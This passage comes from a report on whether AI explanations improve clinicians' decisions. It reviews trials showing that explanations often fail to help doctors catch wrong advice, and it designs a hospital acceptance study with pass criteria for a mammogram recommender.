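With the biased model, explanations recovered about 2.3 points of the loss, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2. The explanations might therefore have slightly worsened the loss or prevented more than half of it. People often cite the study as proof that explanations do not help, which slightly overstates its findings.

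The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations revealed the bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but the clinicians' accuracy still did not recover.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) studied treatment instead of diagnosis. On a computer, 86 intensive-care doctors each worked through 16 sepsis cases, prescribing intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Some cases came with no extra information, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, some with an AI's suggested doses, and some with the AI's doses and a list of the inputs that mattered most.

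The AI's suggestion shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour on its own and 85 ml an hour with an explanation. Vasopressor doses shifted by the same amount with or without an explanation. Since nobody knows the correct dose for such patients, the study measured how much the AI influenced prescriptions, not whether the prescriptions were correct.

Nagendran and colleagues also asked the doctors how useful the explanations were. The answers did not correlate with how closely those doctors had followed the explained advice. A supplier's survey showing that users find its explanations useful is therefore weak evidence that the explanations affect decisions, let alone improve them.

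Sivaraman, Bukowski and Kahn (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, watched 24 intensive-care clinicians use AI advice about sepsis on real patients' cases. Explanations generally raised the clinicians' confidence in the AI. But they often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed other parts, which the researchers call negotiation. A doctor using the mammogram recommender might agree to the ultrasound but schedule it for six months later. A study that records only whether she chose the top option would miss the delay.

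### Newer trials of heat maps and reasons

In most later trials, as in the study by Nagendran and colleagues, the recommendation had a large effect and the explanation added little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right in 82.5% of readings without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias.

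*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025) had a similar result for estimates of gestational age. Clinicians made smaller errors with the model's predictions, but adding explanations did not significantly change their reliance or their stated trust. Those who found the explanations helpful gave fewer middling confidence ratings and more high and low ones, so they may have been using the explanations to decide when to be sure. The other clinicians showed no such pattern, a difference that an average over both groups would hide.

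The clearest positive result comes from dermatology. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists judged images with an AI system designed to explain its diagnoses as a dermatologist would. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to recognising melanomas and recognising harmless moles, was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when explanations were added. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but while 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse.

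Studies disagree about which clinicians benefit most from explanations. In the 2023 melanoma study, clinicians with the most experience of skin microscopy gained most from explanations, while those with less gained most from the plain diagnosis. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians gained most and experts gained nothing significant. Hospitals therefore cannot assume that explanations will protect junior staff in particular.

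The confidence figure in the brief display has its own risks. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) tested 28 health professionals on breast cancer decisions. High confidence scores increased trust but led to over-reliance and lower accuracy. Low scores reduced trust and agreement and slowed decisions. The finding is tentative because there were so few participants, but the task is close to the running case. This is another reason to check calibration in the highest band, where the gap was largest in the earlier example.

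Most meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies, don't test the effect of explanations. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies and found that sensitivity was 66% for clinicians alone and 79% with AI. Specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, was 82% alone and 87% with AI. The overall difference was not statistically significant. Because the meta-analysis compared AI with no AI, it cannot show what an explanation contributes.

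### Language models that justify their advice

Large language models can write persuasive reasons for any diagnosis, including a wrong one. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment on how to present those reasons to specialists, and its results appear at first to favour long explanations. In the experiment, 101 US radiologists reviewed 20 cases with CT or MRI images. Each radiologist was randomly assigned to receive no AI assistance, a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with a step-by-step chain of thought.

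Radiologists who saw GPT-4's chain-of-thought reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. But the advice was also slightly more accurate with the reasoning, as GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. That one extra correct case would raise the accuracy of a radiologist who always followed the advice by five points.

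Spitzer and colleagues checked in two ways whether differences in the correctness of the advice explained the benefit of the chain of thought. The chain of thought still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It had no significant effect when they kept only the cases in which all three versions were right or all three were wrong. They argue that this second check discards the cases where support matters most. Even so, the experiment cannot cleanly separate the effect of better explanations from the effect of better advice.

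It also provides little evidence that written reasoning helps doctors catch errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice in 30.4% of cases with a chain of thought and 30.6% with a diagnosis alone. The chain of thought did better only than the list of five diagnoses, where radiologists followed the wrong first choice in 80.0% of such cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. The mammogram recommender's ranked list could have the same effect.

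In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied explanations that cite sources. Their system searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw the system's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

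The reliance measures show what the average hides:

| | A source seemed to support the answer | No source seemed to | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician first wrong: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 110 of 171 (64.3%) |
| AI wrong, physician first right: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

Physicians nearly always resisted a wrong answer that seemed unsupported, but they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support the wrong one. The fourth line of the specification, which requires a quotation that fully supports each claim, is therefore more important.

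Chanda and colleagues showed the sources to every physician and did not assign them at random. Wrong answers with apparent support may have been more plausible even without the sources, so the figures show an association, not the effect of citing sources. Only 48 of the 736 decisions tested whether physicians could resist wrong advice when their own answer was right.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs, with either a bare prediction and its confidence, a heat map, similar images, or an explanation from a language model. The bare prediction helped most. According to DHInsights, accuracy rose by 25.8% with the prediction alone and 17.7% with the language model's explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. These experienced clinicians appeared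 resilient when the AI was wrong.

In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes the lead author's view that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against her training. That may be true, but these physicians named the right condition first in only 11.5% of cases without AI. Wrong advice can lower accuracy only by changing answers that would have been right, and these physicians had few of those. The breast specialists who use the mammogram recommender would start with much higher accuracy, so wrong advice could lower it more.

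Xu and colleagues also tested 623 lay people on whether a mole was cancerous. When the AI was wrong, the language model's explanations lowered their accuracy by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6 points for a prediction without an explanation. Doctors should therefore be careful about giving patients explanations written for clinicians.

Trials that gave clinicians access to a language model have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one by Goh and colleagues in which GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, and a later one in which physicians made better management decisions but took longer. It also reports a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, which found that clinicians with a language model outperformed clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures. The effects varied by model and type of case, and there was a substantial risk of publication bias. None of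 these results isolates the effect of the model's explanations.

### Objections to the evidence

Nearly all these experiments used vignettes or exam-style questions, and the results could differ in either direction in clinical practice. Doctors have more reason to check a recommendation when an error could harm a real patient, but less time to do so in a busy clinic. They may also already know the patient.

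More realistic studies are rare. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* put physicians in a physical simulation of an intensive-care unit, where they changed their prescription in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. So AI can influence physicians in settings more realistic than questions on a computer screen. By contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations, where the notes of physicians with and without the chatbot's help were practically indistinguishable. This suggests that physicians did not copy the chatbot's assessments, but it does not show how they respond to a clear mistake.

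A second objection is that the explanations were poor. Nagendran and colleagues concede that a list of important inputs is a basic kind of explanation, and some doctors in their study thought the listed inputs made no physiological sense. The gain from dermatologist-like explanations is some evidence that better explanations help.

The quality of an explanation is only part of the problem. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment followed correct diagnoses about as often when the chain of thought contained errors (94.0%) as when it did not (90.8%). The heat maps in Jabbour and colleagues' study were good enough to reveal the bias, but a clinician had to notice a bright patch over bone and work out that the model was using a sign of age. A written reason such as "mother's breast cancer at 44" is much easier to check. It could plausibly help a doctor catch the stepmother error,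 but the trials described here did not test this.

Training might also change the results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that language models help more when physicians receive training in AI. That work concerns the use of language models in general, and automation bias can persist after training, so a hospital should run its test with doctors who have completed the training it will provide.

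There is better evidence on the timing of advice. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, physicians and lay people did worse on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) likewise reports that physicians were more susceptible to wrong suggestions that came early. However, Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy when they came before physicians had formed a hypothesis and made little difference afterwards. The findings are compatible because early advice has more influence whether it is right or wrong. Asking physicians to make their own diagnosis first is therefore safer when the system makes many mistakes, but less useful when it makes few.

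### A rising average with more uncaught errors

Suppose doctors make 1,000 decisions with each version of the mammogram recommender's screen, and a panel of breast specialists agrees with the recommender in 800 of the cases (invented figures).

| | Correct when the recommender is right (800) | Correct when it is wrong (200) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 560 (70%) | 120 (60%) | 680 (68.0%) |
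| Recommendation alone | 656 (82%) | 84 (42%) | 740 (74.0%) |
| Recommendation with explanation | 704 (88%) | 68 (34%) | 772 (77.2%) |

A supplier could truthfully advertise that explanations raise accuracy by 3.2 points. But they also make doctors worse at catching the recommender's errors, and the overall gain depends on how rare those errors are:

0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 8 = 3.2

Here 6 is the gain in percentage points when the recommender is right, and 8 is the loss when it is wrong. At the hospital in the earlier calibration example, where the panel agreed with only 74% of recommendations, the gain would shrink to 2.4 points. It disappears when the recommender is right in a proportion a of cases such that:

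6a = 8(1 − a), so a = 8/14 ≈ 57%

The average also counts all mistakes equally. The explanation gained 48 correct decisions and lost 16. The 48 might be unnecessary ultrasounds that doctors avoided, and the 16 might be tests that women needed and did not get. In that case, the explanation would do net harm if a missed test is more than three times as bad as an unnecessary one, and most doctors would probably say it is.

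### An acceptance study for the recommender

A hospital can use copies of past records to look for this pattern before it accepts the software. Each doctor reads 60 cases in three sessions of 20, with a different version of the screen in each session.

| Version | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| No AI | The patient's record and the radiologist's report |
| Recommendation alone | The same, with the ranked list of options |
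| Recommendation with explanation | The same, with the full brief display and the answers available on request |

Investigators randomize the order of the sessions and which doctors see each case in which version. Each case appears in all three versions, so that no version has easier patients. The recommendation for each case must be the same with and without the explanation, which avoids the difficulty in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment. All participants first read the data summary and complete the training exercise, as they would before using the software.

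The specialist panel decides in advance which follow-up decisions are acceptable for each patient, and the hospital drops cases on which the panel cannot agree. A pilot with other doctors can check the designers' ratings of the AI's advice as safe or unsafe. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, agreement was 93%. Because doctors negotiate with the AI's advice, participants should enter what they would order and when, instead of clicking "accept" or "reject".

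A small study may need to include deliberately wrong recommendations, because a good system makes too few errors for the study to measure their effect. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings. In 12 of those, pathologists adopted the model's error and became less accurate. Those 12 were 0.2% of all readings, but 10% of the readings in which the model was wrong.

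The hospital should therefore include six wrong recommendations in each AI session, two of each of these kinds:

- The software used a wrong fact, such as a stepmother's cancer recorded as the mother's, and a note elsewhere in the record gives the correct one.
- The list leaves out the best option, such as a biopsy.
- The facts are right but the ranking is wrong.

The best errors to use in a test are real ones from the software's past output. To test an error based on a wrong fact, the developer can alter the record and run the software on it, so that doctors see the explanation it would produce. Doctors should see several correct recommendations first, as in the mammogram experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, because those who see an error immediately may be unusually suspicious for the rest of the session. The researchers should tell them afterwards which recommendations were wrong.

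Six wrong recommendations in 20 cases is more than doctors should expect to see in practice. The analyst therefore calculates doctors' accuracy separately for right and wrong recommendations, then weights the two results by the recommender's real error rate, as in the invented example.

A further check can show whether doctors use the explanations at all. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* replaced the real explanations in 10 cases with randomly shuffled ones, without telling the clinicians. The hospital could add two such cases to the end of the session with explanations. If doctors follow the recommendations just as readily in those cases, the content of the explanations isn't influencing their decisions.

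Half of the doctors, chosen at random, should record a provisional decision before they see the recommendation. Their answers are used to calculate the two reliance measures. The other half see the recommendation immediately, as they would in a clinic that doesn't require a provisional decision. Comparing the two groups shows whether the software should ask for one in routine use.

**Number of doctors.** With 30 doctors, each AI version produces 30 × 6 = 180 decisions on wrong recommendations. If about half are correct, the 95% interval for the difference between the two versions extends roughly this far on either side:

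1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/180 + 0.5 × 0.5/180) ≈ 0.10, or 10 percentage points

This figure is approximate because one doctor's decisions tend to resemble each other, and a statistician should allow for that. Each kind of error has only 60 decisions per version, which widens the interval to about 18 points, so the study can detect only large differences between kinds of error. At two minutes a case, each doctor needs two hours. Few hospitals have 30 suitable doctors, but several hospitals could share a study, or the developer could pay an independent group to run it.

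The software should record the time from opening a case to entering a decision. In Nagendran and colleagues' study, explanations made no significant difference to decision time, which averaged 79 seconds with the AI's suggestion alone and 83 seconds with an explanation. The hospital should report times separately for right and wrong recommendations, because an explanation that slows doctors down mainly when the recommendation is wrong is working as intended.

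The hospital has to set pass marks before the study starts. The thresholds here are invented starting points. Overall accuracy at the AI's real error rate should be higher with the explained recommendation than with no AI, including when a missed test counts three times as much as an unnecessary one. When the recommendation is wrong, the confidence interval should rule out a loss in accuracy of more than 10 percentage points compared with the recommendation alone. A non-significant difference is not enough, as the wide interval in Jabbour and colleagues' study shows. The median decision should take no more than 15 seconds longer than with the recommendation alone. Trust and agreement need no pass mark, because a higher figure can be good or bad.

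If the explanation makes doctors worse at catching errors, the developer can change the display, for example by removing the confidence figure, and test it again. If the explanation makes no difference, the hospital can keep it for correcting records and investigating complaints, but should not rely on it to prevent mistakes.

The seventh line of the specification is therefore:

Before routine use, the developer shall support an independent study in which clinicians like the intended users assess past cases with no AI, with the recommendation alone, and with the recommendation and its explanation. The study shall include deliberately wrong recommendations, with the explanations the software actually produces for them. It shall report appropriate reliance, decision time, and accuracy on right and wrong recommendations separately, all with 95% confidence intervals. At the recommender's real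 error rate, clinicians shall be more accurate with the explained recommendation than with no AI, including when missed tests count for more than unnecessary ones. The results shall rule out that adding the explanation lowers accuracy on wrong recommendations by more than 10 percentage points. The hospital shall not accept ratings of trust or satisfaction as evidence that explanations improve decisions. The developer shall support a new study after any major change to the display.
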